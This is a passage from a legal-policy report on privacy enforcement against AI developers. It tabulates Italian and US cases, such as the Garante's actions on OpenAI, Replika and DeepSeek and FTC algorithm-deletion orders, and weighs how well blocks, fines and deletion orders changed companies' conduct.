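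Plaintiffs who have standing must still show harm under the claim they bring. Courts are reluctant to find an invasion of privacy when a post was public, and unjust enrichment is hard to prove because one post adds almost nothing to a model's value. Illinois residents with biometric claims avoid much of this because BIPA fixes damages in advance and requires no financial loss. A suit about scraped text would have better prospects if the plaintiff could show that the text was never public and that the model had disclosed it. Plaintiffs may also be able to sue in state courts, which don't have to apply the federal rule on standing.

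### What happened to the models

The table covers the Italian and American cases above, with the position at the latest report.

| Case | Violation found or alleged | Remedy | Did the model survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Italy** | No proof of a legal basis before launch; poor notices; no age checks; unreported breach | Temporary block; €15 million fine and campaign, both annulled | Yes |
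| **Replika, Italy** | No valid legal basis; poor notices; missing safeguards | €5 million fine, under appeal in May 2025; order to comply | Yes; training under separate inquiry |
| **DeepSeek, Italy** | Failure to satisfy the Garante about Italians' data | Block on processing | Yes, including outside the service |
| **Cambridge Analytica, US** | Illegal collection of Facebook data | Deletion of data and algorithms | No, but the company was bankrupt |
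| **Everalbum, US** | Kept photos from deactivated accounts; misled users about face recognition | Deletion of photos and models | No |
| **WW International, US** | Children's data without parental consent | $1.5 million penalty; deletion of data and algorithms | No |
| **Rite Aid, US** | Harmful use of face recognition | Five-year ban on such use; deletion of images and algorithms | No |
| **OkCupid and Clarifai, US** | OkCupid shared photos contrary to its privacy policy | Ban on misrepresentation; no fine | No; Clarifai certified deletion |

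### Which measures changed conduct

The temporary block on ChatGPT produced the quickest change. Within about a month, OpenAI had published information about training, added a way to object and introduced an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks none of this would have happened voluntarily. That is hard to prove, since OpenAI was also under pressure from investigations elsewhere. But OpenAI did act within the deadlines the order set. The changes mostly affected how OpenAI treated people, and did not remove the scraped pages from models it had already trained.

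Fines have achieved less. OpenAI's fine no longer stands, and Clearview has not paid its EU fines. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Regulators can avoid both kinds of mistake by handing cases over when a lead authority appears and by giving fuller reasons. The threat of a fine may also influence developers that never face a case, though this is hard to measure.

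The commitments the DPC negotiated with Meta and X have had more visible results, but such agreements set no precedent. Other developers can't tell from them which of Meta's safeguards the law requires and which Meta offered voluntarily.

The FTC's deletion orders are the only measures discussed here that have forced companies to destroy models. But they concerned specialised systems whose developers could identify the data at issue. In a large language model, the unlawfully processed pages may be a small part of trillions of tokens, and a developer could argue that deleting the whole model is disproportionate. The timing of an intervention therefore matters. Meta had not yet trained on the disputed posts when the DPC objected, so it could wait and change its plan. Once a company has finished training and customers depend on the model, an authority has to choose between a fine that leaves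 the model in use and a deletion order that is much harder to defend in court.
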